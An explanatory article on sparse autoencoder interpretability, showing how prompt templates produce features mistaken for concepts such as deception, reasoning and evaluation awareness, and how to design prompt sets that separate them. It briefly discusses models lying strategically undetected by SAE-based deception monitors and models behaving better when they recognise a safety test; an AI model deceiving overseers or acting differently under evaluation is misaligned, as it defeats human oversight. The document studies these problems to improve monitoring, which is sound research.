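# Telling template artifacts from concept features in sparse autoencoders

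## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how a template can pass for a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to split a language model's internal activity into many units called features. Many features respond to something a person can easily name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Arabic, so researchers also search for features that represent less tangible things, such as deception and reasoning. They usually search with prompts written for the purpose, which tend to share wording. A feature that responds only to the shared words can then look exactly like a feature for the concept.

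### From tokens to features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation, which is typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The activation depends on the token and the text before it. Individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

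An SAE turns this list into a much longer one that consists almost entirely of zeros. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder computes the value of feature $i$ as

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation of one token, $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is the row of learned weights that belongs to feature $i$, $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A feature "fires" on a token when its value there is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that fired:

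$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $F$ the number of features in the dictionary and $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ a learned constant vector. The learned vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$; when the feature fires, it adds this vector, multiplied by its value, to the sum. Training looks for the weights that minimise the loss

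$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge on every feature that fires, in proportion to its value and the length of its direction, and $\lambda$ sets the rate. The largest of the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 fired on an average token. A common alternative keeps only the $k$ largest values on each token and needs no charge; the SAEs in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) use a $k$ of 50 or 100.

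Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Training favours whatever directions rebuild the activations cheaply, and a phrase that recurs word for word is cheap to rebuild. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, work this out for an idealised case. They write the activation on a piece of reasoning text as $\mathbf{h} = a\mathbf{v}_1 + b\mathbf{g}$. The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ belongs to a cue that is always there, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is a random vector over $k-1$ other directions (this $k$ is a count of directions, unrelated to the one above), which stands for the many ways of phrasing the same reasoning. They assume a dictionary that contains every one of these directions. The sparsity charge then takes $\lambda/2$ off each coefficient and sets the smaller ones to zero. The cue is one large coefficient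 and survives, while the varied part consists of many small ones. Of its squared length, the amount that survives is on average at most

$$b^2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a hundred directions for the varied part, $u$ is 2.5. The varied part then keeps at most 1.4% of its squared length, and the cue keeps 56%. The calculation leaves out SAE training entirely, and Ma and colleagues offer it only as motivation for their experiments. But it gives a reason to expect features for fixed wording wherever fixed wording accompanies a concept.

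### How a feature gets its name

The oldest way to label an SAE feature is to collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what they share. Templeton and colleagues present their features through examples from the top 20 texts, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends the method on the ground that a sparse feature should respond only to a certain pattern or concept. Even then, a pattern need not be a concept, and people find patterns readily. Before anyone applied SAEs to language models, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried the same method on single neurons of the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora, and to sentences that open with a date when they came from Wikipedia. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten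 sentences for 20 of 25 neurons. They did just as well with random directions (27 of 33), whereas random sentences gave a pattern in only 4 of 29 sets.

No one can read the top texts of millions of features, so a second language model now does most of the labelling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran an SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and gave an explainer model 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the firing tokens marked and their values listed. The explainer wrote a short description of the feature. A scorer model then used the description to guess which new excerpts make the feature fire, and the label was scored on how well it guessed. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the top excerpts alone describe those excerpts accurately but often miss the rest of the feature's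 activity, while labels written from the whole range of values can be too broad to mean much. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top excerpts with five from each quartile of the nonzero values.

A fluent label can still be wrong. GPT-5 labelled one feature of a Llama 3.1 SAE "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write text to fit that label, and the feature's value on the text was 0. The feature actually fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. He and colleagues picked this example to show off their own labelling method, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

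The third route starts from the concept. In contrastive selection, researchers assemble prompts that have the concept and prompts that lack it, run both through the SAE and keep the features whose activity differs most. Ma and colleagues set the procedure out exactly. They reduce each text $x$ to one number per feature, the highest value on any of its tokens: $a_i(x) = \max_t f_i(x,t)$. They then compute Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two group means in units of the spread within the groups,

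$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}}{s_{\mathrm{pooled}}}$$

where $\bar a_i^{+}$ is the mean over texts with the concept, $\bar a_i^{-}$ the mean over texts without it, and $s_{\mathrm{pooled}}$ the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. The 100 features with the highest $d$ become the candidates. Most of the trouble with templates enters here, because the researcher writes or chooses both groups of text.

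### A phrase that separates the prompts perfectly

Suppose someone wants to find a deception feature and writes forty prompts. Twenty ask for deception, and each begins "You must hide from the user that", followed by a fact such as "the battery overheats", "the refund period has ended" or "a stranger has read the files". The other twenty ask for an honest answer about the same facts and do not contain the phrase.

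The fixed wording of a prompt is its template, and the place where the fact goes is a slot. A family is a group of prompts that share a task, scenario or set of demonstrations. A family about a seller who conceals a defect could contain more than one template, including "Make sure the customer never learns that". A concept feature follows a meaning across the different wordings that express it. A template artifact is a feature that follows the wording or format of the prompts but was mistaken for a concept feature. There may be nothing wrong with the feature itself. If it follows the words "hide from", for example, the mistake is in naming it after a concept.

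Suppose one feature fires only on "hide from". Its peak value averages 8 on the deceptive prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and is 0 on all the honest ones, so $d$ is about 23. A second feature tracks deception itself, with some noise, as real features do. Its peak value averages 5 on the deceptive prompts and 1 on the honest ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, so its $d$ is 2. That is already high compared with the experiments of Ma and colleagues, where the top 100 features averaged between 0.675 and 1.043. Yet contrastive selection ranks the phrase feature far above the deception feature. Writing two thousand prompts in the same way would not help, because the phrase and the deception would still always occur together, and no statistic on such data can separate them.

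The top examples are misleading in the same way. Within the prompt set, the twenty texts that activate the feature most strongly are the twenty deceptive prompts, and the variety of facts in the slot makes it look as if one idea runs through very different material. A general corpus is better but may not be enough, because the phrase also appears there in sentences about what a man chose to hide from his wife or what a firm tried to hide from its auditors, and the label "concealing information from someone" fits all of them. The label would probably score well too, because few of the randomly drawn inactive excerpts will describe concealment in other words. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder inactive examples, on which a feature with a similar direction fires. These would show that the label is wrong only if some neighbouring feature responds to concealment however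 people phrase it.

What the forty prompts lack is any text in which the phrase and the deception come apart.

| Prompt | In the set? | Deceptive? | Phrase feature | Deception feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You must hide from the user that the battery overheats. | yes | yes | fires | fires |
| Tell the user that the battery overheats. | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| The battery overheats. Assure the user that it is safe. | no | yes | 0 | fires |
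| Explain to the user how deer hide from wolves. | no | no | fires | 0 |

The last two rows correspond to two of Ma and colleagues' conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. The feature must stay stable when a paraphrase keeps the reasoning but changes the words, and it must not fire on text that merely contains the typical phrases. Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict. Few real features will meet it perfectly, and how much failure to tolerate is a matter of judgement.

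The constructed case resembles published work. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picks out the two features in each layer that differ most between truthful and deceptive inputs, and describes them as "deception-associated features". Their values are nearly all-or-nothing, high under one type of instruction and low under the other. Either a deception feature or a feature for a few words of the instruction could produce this pattern.

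Instructed deception involves more than the wording of the prompt. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares activation directions, not SAE features, in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It finds a cosine similarity of 0.519 between spontaneous and instructed fabrication, against 0.011 by chance, so the two settings evidently share something. But the labels for instructed deception came from the prompt condition, while a judge labelled the spontaneous cases, and the paper suggests that this difference may have reduced the reliance on features specific to one setting.

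### The two errors of a screen

A screen is any rule for deciding which candidate features to keep and which to drop. One such rule uses entropy, which is low when a few templates account for most of a feature's activity. Any screen can mistakenly keep a template artifact, which is called a missed artifact, or drop a real concept feature, which is called a false discard.

If someone monitors a model for deception with a feature that is really a template artifact, the monitor will flag harmless text that fits the template, such as a sentence about deer, and miss lies that are worded differently. The missed lies are more dangerous because people can easily take a lack of alarms as evidence that the model is honest. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that automatically labelled deception features in SAEs for Gemma and Llama models seldom fired while the models lied strategically. The paper does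 not show that templates caused this, but the labels would have been unreliable for monitoring whatever the cause.

Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{w}_i$, with a positive $\alpha$ to strengthen the feature and a negative one to suppress it. Steering an artifact may change the model's phrasing without changing its behavior. Ma and colleagues note that steering a feature for "wait" can make a model write the word more often without changing how it reasons. In *The Secret Agenda*, turning the labelled deception features up or down did not stop the lies. Someone who mistakes an artifact for a concept when explaining a model also makes a false claim about what the model represents, and others may build on that claim.

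Most concept features that are mistaken for template artifacts and discarded are narrow, meaning that their concept occurs in few contexts. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of SAE features that include one for meningitis symptoms and one for North Dakota and its communities. If a prompt set had only one family of medical prompts, the meningitis feature would fire only in that family, as would an artifact of the family's wording. Without such a feature, a monitor can miss the rare concept, and someone explaining the model's behavior may wrongly conclude that the model has no feature for it.

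How much harm a false discard does depends on whether another method can replace the feature. Peng and colleagues review evaluations in which simpler methods did better than SAEs at detecting or steering towards a concept the researcher had named in advance. A user who already knows the concept can use those methods instead, and for steering in particular the loss may be small. Peng and colleagues also argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Simpler methods can't replace a discarded feature for such concepts, since no one will train a detector for a concept they have never heard of. A false discard is also less likely to be noticed than a missed artifact, because researchers rarely go back to discarded features, while a missed artifact stays on the list of candidates, where a later test can still catch it.

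## Cases in which a supposed concept feature followed the wording

In a later test of this kind, Ma and colleagues took candidate reasoning features, which separate reasoning text from ordinary text, and tried to make them fire on text that contained no reasoning.

### Inserting the words without the reasoning

Ma and colleagues took reasoning text from two datasets. s1K-1.1 contains 1,000 hard mathematics problems with chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. The General Inquiry dataset has 6,000 questions from many fields, also with written-out reasoning. For text without reasoning, they used the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each corpus, cut them to 64 tokens and took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's $d$. Each feature also needed a $d$ of at least 0.3, a p-value of at most 0.01 after correction for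 the number of features, and a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6. ROC-AUC is the chance that a feature's value is higher on a random reasoning text than on a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Besides reasoning, a worked mathematics problem and a web page from these corpora differ in subject, notation and tone, and a feature for any of these differences can become a candidate. Comparing long and short answers to the same questions would at least hold the subject fixed, and might produce fewer such candidates.

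For each candidate, Ma and colleagues ranked the tokens of the reasoning corpus by the feature's average value on them. They then inserted three of the top ten tokens into each of 500 web texts, which is about 5% of a 64-token text. They tried eight methods, including putting the tokens at the start, scattering them through the text and replacing random words with them. Some methods inserted sequences of two or three tokens instead. For each method, they compared the feature's peak value with and without the insertion, again using Cohen's $d$. They classified the feature by the strongest of the eight effects, counting 0.8 as large, 0.5 as medium and 0.2 as weak.

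In the version published at ICML 2026, 45% to 90% of the candidates in the main experiments showed at least a weak effect, and 23% to 66% showed a large one. The last three rows of the table come from experiments in the appendix.

| Model | Layer | s1K-1.1: large effect | s1K-1.1: any effect | General Inquiry: large effect | General Inquiry: any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 17 | 54% | 79% | 47% | 83% |
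| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 22 | 23% | 45% | 33% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 27 | 38% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 17 | 58% | 90% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 22 | 63% | 90% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 27 | 66% | 89% | 39% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 46% | 77% | 25% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 37% | 83% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 8% | 46% | 6% | 43% |
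| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 2% | 56% | 1% | 43% |

The weak effects are probably real, because with 500 texts in each group, the best of eight attempts would reach 0.2 by chance less than 1% of the time. But 0.2 is small compared with the original separation between reasoning and web text, which averaged 0.6 or more in every experiment, so a weak response to the inserted tokens leaves most of that separation unexplained. This matters most for the two Gemma 2 models, where about half the candidates responded but hardly any did so strongly. Their SAEs come from an older release than those for Gemma 3, so the difference could come from the models or the SAEs.

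How fully the insertion imitates reasoning text also depends on whether means or medians are compared. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at layer 22, on s1K-1.1, the mean value was 416.5 on plain web text, 549.8 after the insertion and 558.3 on reasoning text. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2. The inserted tokens therefore closed 94% of the gap between web text and reasoning text in the mean, but only 36% in the median.

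A large effect does not prove that a feature is an artifact. Ma and colleagues chose the inserted tokens because the feature fires on them, and many concepts have words specific to them. A meningitis feature would presumably fire if someone inserted "meningitis" into a recipe, but that would not be evidence against the feature. The test counts against a feature only when the inserted tokens don't convey the concept by themselves, as with "wait" and reasoning.

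### Sentence patterns behind the remaining features

Ma and colleagues did not accept the unresponsive features as reasoning features either. They gave up to 20 from each experiment to Gemini 3 Pro, which proposed what each feature detects based on its top tokens and top texts. Gemini then wrote five texts that fit the proposal but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning of the top texts but changed the words. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if the feature's value rose above half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted against it if the value stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search ended after three counterexamples of each kind were found, or after ten rounds.

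None of the 248 features from the main experiments passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of these verdicts. Another 117 features from the three appendix models failed.

In the General Inquiry dataset, feature 1123 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct at layer 22 fires when a model narrates its plan with phrases such as "I first needed to consider". It also fires strongly on a sentence about someone who "first comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans". It fires on the original solution to a subtraction problem about stickers, in which the model announces each step in the first person, but barely fires on a plain solution to the same problem. Gemini concluded that the feature follows a first-person sentence pattern built from words like "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly".

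This is much closer to a template artifact than a feature for the single word "wait" would be. The published examples from General Inquiry share this narrating style, so it accompanies the reasoning just as a template accompanies the concept in a prompt set. The two datasets also produced mostly different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features appeared in both lists. Such a small overlap would be expected if many of the features follow the style or subject of one dataset.

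Still, zero out of 248 is weaker evidence than it seems. The search could try up to fifty texts of each kind and needed only three successes. Ma and colleagues do not report running it on features already known to follow a meaning, so we don't know how many of those it would reject. Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One text counted as "without reasoning" is a step-by-step plan for packing fragile china. A feature that fires on both this plan and a plan for a calculation could represent planning, which is also a concept, though a different one from reasoning in general. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and leave open whether reasoning is spread over many.

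A small steering experiment adds little evidence. Ma and colleagues amplified each of the top three features of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at layer 22, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They summarise the steering results as minimal changes or degradations, which understates the first two drops. The features evidently affect the output, but the experiment added twice each feature's maximum value. Steering that strongly in almost any direction might damage a model, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions.

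### Words with two senses

A feature can depend on words even when the text has no template. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) uses sentences from SemCor, a corpus with hand-labeled word senses. The study covers 407 nouns and verbs that each have two clearly different senses, such as "bank" in finance and "bank" beside a river. If a feature represents a meaning, it should usually fire on one sense and not the other.

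The first comparison was of neurons in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Each pair of sentences shared the word, the sense, both or neither. Sentences with the same word in different senses produced more similar activity than sentences with different words for the same sense. In LLaMA-2-70B, for instance, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared sense.

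They then examined SAEs for GPT-2 at five layers. A feature counted as active for a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. It counted as sense-blind if it fired for both senses and Cohen's $d$ between them was below 0.5. Depending on the layer, 18% to 32% of the active features were sense-blind. An SAE with four times as many features gave almost the same shares, so a shortage of features is unlikely to be the cause. In SAEs for Pythia-410M, the shares were 19% to 36%.

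These percentages are rough. The dataset has about ten sentences per sense, which gives $d$ a standard error of about 0.45. A feature that doesn't distinguish the senses would therefore have a measured $d$ above 0.5 about a quarter of the time, and some features that do distinguish them would fall below 0.5. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so if a sentence begins with "The bank" and mentions the river only later, the activation at "bank" contains no information about which sense is meant, and no SAE could recover it.

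A sense-blind feature, which fires equally on both senses of a word, does not necessarily follow the word itself. A feature for nouns or for formal prose would also fire equally on both kinds of bank. The paper's most striking example, feature 5132 at layer 8 of the smaller GPT-2 SAE, has this problem. It fires about equally on both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell". Its automatic label on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes the form of the words. But it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, and a feature that fires that often will fire on both senses of many words whatever it represents. So although the example is good evidence that the label is wrong, it does little to show that the feature depends on particular words.

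A feature that depends on a word can also be active across many templates. A feature for the word "bank" would fire in every template that contains the word. If its activity were spread evenly over those templates, comparing templates alone would not show that the feature depends on the word.

### Evaluation features and the format of a test

A model that recognises a safety test before release may behave better during the test than after release. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied it in 37 open models and also looked for SAE features that represent it. Their SAE analysis, which they call exploratory, covered one small model, Gemma-3-1B-Instruct.

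Tests usually have a recognisable format, with numbered problems and answer choices, while ordinary requests are more casual. To separate a prompt's format from whether it is a test, Nayan and colleagues used a dataset by Viliana Devbunova in which test prompts and deployment prompts (those from ordinary use) each occur in both benchmark and casual format. They looked for the features whose average value differed most between test and deployment prompts, then decoded those features into vocabulary tokens to interpret them. Most of them decoded to formatting tokens.

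Feature 547 had the largest difference in favour of tests, with an average of 23.1 on test prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts. Contrastive selection would have picked it as an evaluation feature. The averages for each type of prompt look very different:

| Format | Purpose | Feature 134 | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | test | 34.9 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Benchmark | deployment (formal) | 27.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
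| Benchmark | deployment (rewritten) | 33.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Casual | test | 49.3 | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Casual | deployment (formal) | 37.1 | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| Casual | deployment (matched) | 44.1 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Feature 547 barely activates on any type of benchmark prompt, including the tests. On casual prompts, its activation is about as high for formal deployment prompts as for tests. The overall difference comes almost entirely from the matched deployment prompts, where the average is only 13.8. The feature doesn't represent evaluation. Nayan and colleagues believe it responds to question-and-answer formatting, such as the labels "Problem" and "Choices", but this is hard to reconcile with its near-zero values on benchmark prompts.

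They describe feature 15800 as the only feature with a clear interpretation. It decodes to words for "statement" in several languages, which fits the way some benchmarks ask a model to judge assertions. But it fires on tests only when they are in benchmark format, and its average on casual tests is 0.04. It could represent either a standard phrase in benchmark questions or the narrow concept of judging assertions. We can't tell which from these averages, because the table does not show whether the feature fires on assertions worded differently.

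Feature 134 is more active on tests than on deployment prompts in both formats, as an evaluation feature should be, but the difference is modest. The feature is active on all six types of prompt, and it is more active on casual deployment prompts than on most benchmark tests. It would therefore be a poor detector without a correction for format.

The format features could still be useful for understanding the models, because the models may also rely on format. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct distinguished tests from ordinary conversations with a ROC-AUC of 0.676 on chat transcripts, but only 0.508 on Devbunova's dataset. For such a model, a feature for benchmark formatting could accurately describe how it recognises a test, and the only mistake would be to call the feature awareness. Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, the model in the SAE analysis, had the best score on that dataset, but it was only 0.622. The model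 may therefore have some information about a prompt's purpose that no single feature represents. Nayan and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate tests from deployment. The direction it found had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20 with that of any feature.

### Gendered words in biographies

A feature that follows words can be what a user needs. SHIFT, for example, is a method for correcting a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut. In its best-known test, a classifier must predict people's professions from short biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. Gender and profession are correlated in the test's training data, so the classifier learns to rely on gender. A person then looks through the SAE features that influence the classifier and removes the ones that concern gender.

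Sam Marks, who co-developed SHIFT, acknowledged on the Alignment Forum that deleting the gendered tokens also performs well on this task. His comment leaves open whether deletion fully matches the SAE method. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, and he became less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated shortcuts. He still held that a person can remove a known shortcut through SAE features without labelled data that isolates it.

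The result makes it plausible that the gender features were mostly features for words like "she" and "his", but it doesn't prove it, because deleting those words would also remove evidence used by a feature that tracked gender as a meaning. Telling the two apart would require biographies that reveal gender in some other way, for example by mentioning attendance at a girls' school. The difference hardly matters for the original task, because the shortcut itself may consist mostly of such words, but it would matter a great deal if someone took the same features as evidence of how the model represents gender.

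The post Marks was commenting on, by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes another use for such features, one in which it helps that they follow the wording. The team trained classifiers on SAE features to detect harmful requests, and the features let it quickly find misleading correlations in its dataset, which it then cleaned up. The team thinks it could plausibly have found them without an SAE, given more time.

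### Why short cues come out on top

Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to sparsity. Their calculation for a charge on active features, in which the constant cue survives and most of the varied reasoning does not, has a counterpart for SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest values on each token. If the varied part is spread over $m$ directions, the share of its squared length that survives is on average at most

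$$\frac{K}{m}\left(2\ln(2m)+2\right)$$

With $K = 50$ and $m = 3{,}000$, this is 32%. With a hundred directions, it exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. For this type of SAE, then, the argument depends on reasoning being spread over far more directions than the SAE can use at once. That may be true, but Ma and colleagues assume it without measuring it.

Contrastive selection then adds a bias of its own. Suppose that a feature has the value 1 in a share $p$ of the reasoning texts and is 0 in all other texts, and that both groups are the same size. Its Cohen's $d$ is

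$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}}$$

A feature for a cue that occurs in 90% of the reasoning texts has a $d$ of 4.2. If the reasoning is divided among twenty features, each for one way of reasoning that occurs in 5% of the texts, each feature has a $d$ of only 0.32, although together they could cover every text. Ranking by $d$ therefore puts the cue feature first and the twenty reasoning features far down the list.

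The additional thresholds make selection more likely to drop narrow concept features before any screen for template artifacts begins. If ties count as half, a feature that never fires on ordinary text must still fire on at least a fifth of the reasoning texts to reach a ROC-AUC of 0.6.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue instead that SAE features are often specific to single tokens because SAE training treats each token as an independent example. They give the example of a feature labeled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". The meaning of a passage usually changes slowly from one token to the next, while grammar and word choice change quickly, but the usual loss does not reward a feature for staying active while the subject stays the same.

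Their remedy reserves a fifth of the features for high-level content and adds a term to the loss for these features alone. Half of the term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(s(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(s(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)})\right)}$$

where $\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}$ is the list of high-level feature values on token $t$ of example $i$, $s$ is cosine similarity and $N$ is the number of examples in the batch. The other half is the same with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. The term is small when neighbouring tokens of one text have similar high-level features and tokens of different texts do not.

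Bhalla and colleagues trained such SAEs on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B, with 16,000 features, about 20 of them active per token. They then used the features to predict the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from. The new SAEs did clearly better than two standard kinds on both tasks, and as well or slightly worse at predicting a word's part of speech.

This suggests that sparsity is not the whole explanation, since the new SAEs were just as sparse as the ones they beat. But the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the extra term directly rewards features that stay the same throughout a text, and a question's subject and identity are the same for all its tokens. It would be stronger evidence if the features also stayed active when the same content was worded differently.

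The remedy may not help much with template artifacts, because a prompt's format is often as constant as its subject. A feature for multiple-choice questions or first-person planning could stay active from the first token to the last and have a different activation on most other texts in the batch, so the extra term would reward it as high-level content. An SAE trained with this term could have fewer features for single words and still have many for templates.

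## Building a prompt set that can separate concept from template

Changing how SAEs are trained may still leave many features that respond to templates, so researchers need prompts that expose them. Whether a prompt set can do this depends on how it combines the concept with the wording.

### Why more prompts do not help

In the earlier set of forty prompts, the deceptive ones all share the "hide from the user" template. Suppose that the honest ones all share a "tell the user" template. Let $c$ be 1 for a deceptive prompt and 0 for an honest one, and let $t$ be 1 for the "hide" template and 0 for the "tell" template. The average peak value of a feature is then

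$$\bar a(c,t) = \mu + \alpha c + \beta t + \gamma ct$$

where $\mu$ is the average on honest "tell" prompts, $\alpha$ is what deception adds to them, $\beta$ is what the "hide" template adds to an honest prompt, and $\gamma$ is any further change when both are present. In this set, $c$ and $t$ are always equal, so a researcher can compute only two averages, $\mu$ and $\mu+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$. More prompts give a more precise estimate of the sum $\alpha+\beta+\gamma$, but they give no information about how it divides into its three parts.

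The same is true of any other statistic. A researcher could swap the labels "deceptive" and "hide template" without changing any number in the data, so Cohen's $d$, a classifier's accuracy and the entropy of the feature's activity would stay the same.

Take the earlier feature for "hide from", with its peak value of 8. In the uncrossed design, each concept condition has its own template:

| Template | Deceptive | Honest |
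|---|---|---|
| You must hide from the user that the battery overheats. | 8 | no prompts |
| The battery overheats. Tell the user that it is unsafe. | no prompts | 0 |

A feature for deception with the same peak value would produce the same table. In a crossed design, every concept condition appears in every template, which fills the two empty cells:

| Template | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
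| You must (not) hide from the user that the battery overheats. | "must hide": 8 | "must not hide": 8 |
| The battery overheats. Tell the user that it is (un)safe. | "safe": 0 | "unsafe": 0 |

Now $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 8, so the feature follows the template. A deception feature would have high values in the left column and low values in the right. A feature for a single word in the slots could not easily produce this pattern, because "must hide" and "safe" have no word in common.

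A feature that fires only in the upper left cell is harder to interpret. It may respond to the exact words "must hide", which "not" interrupts, or it may represent a narrow concept, such as an order to conceal something. Feature 15800 in the evaluation study by Nayan and colleagues had this pattern, firing on tests only when they were in benchmark format. Another template that orders concealment in different words, such as "Make sure the customer never learns that", would help decide between the two explanations.

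### Writing the prompts

Building the prompt set starts with a list of the wordings in which the concept occurs. For deception, these include orders to lie, hints that a customer need not know something, and situations that give a model a reason to lie without instructing it to. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this on a small scale, using one dataset that implies a temporal preference and another that contains explicit time words. A probe trained on the implicit dataset reached 99.2% accuracy there and more than 95% on the explicit one. Both datasets were needed to check whether the probe depended on the vocabulary of its training data.

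The next step is to sort the prompts into families and write several templates for each. If a family has only one template, its task and wording always occur together, which repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. Extra templates also make accidental cues less likely. If a word has a 50% chance of appearing in any one deceptive wording, and the wordings are independent, it has a 25% chance of appearing in both of two wordings but less than a 2% chance of appearing in all of six.

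Every template needs both concept content and control content, and the control prompt should differ from the concept prompt as little as possible apart from the concept itself. *PEAK* (2026), a method for removing concepts from image generators, pairs prompts that describe a concept with prompts that omit it but keep the rest of the scene. It then selects features that are important for the first set and unimportant for the second. A looser control introduces other differences, as happened when Ma and colleagues compared mathematics problems with web pages.

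Leaving something out usually makes a prompt shorter, and length matters when a feature's score is its highest value on any token. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in 18% of 20-token prompts and 45% of 60-token prompts. Researchers should therefore match the two versions in length and in the position of the words that differ. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this to test whether features carry the grammatical number of a subject. It crosses ten templates with 40 subjects and 20 distractor nouns, each in the singular and plural, to produce 32,000 prompts with equal token lengths and matched word positions. Such close matching is possible because grammatical number usually changes only the form of a word, whereas deception can change a whole sentence.

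Even a large set of templates is written for the experiment, so it helps to add sentences from books, websites or real conversations. These sentences won't form a crossed design, and a person or a model has to label them. But a feature that fires on deception in them is less likely to depend on the phrasing of the researcher's own prompts.

The last step is to set aside whole templates for testing before selecting any features. A random split of the prompts would put the same templates in both the selection and test sets, so a feature that responds to their wording would do equally well in both. Results may well not carry over to new templates. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for instance, truth probes trained on statements without an instruction did not transfer consistently to prompts that asked the model to judge correctness.

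The held-back templates should also not share distinctive words with the training templates. *AlignSAE* (2025) has four question templates for each of six relations, such as a person's birth date or university, and holds back two. For birth dates, both training questions contain "born" and both held-back questions contain "birth date". For universities, however, "Which college did … attend?" is a training template and "Which university did … attend?" is held back, so a feature for "attend" could pass that part of the test. In a set of grammar tests, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* changes both the templates and the content words between the selection prompts and the test prompts, which also guards against features for particular words in the slots.

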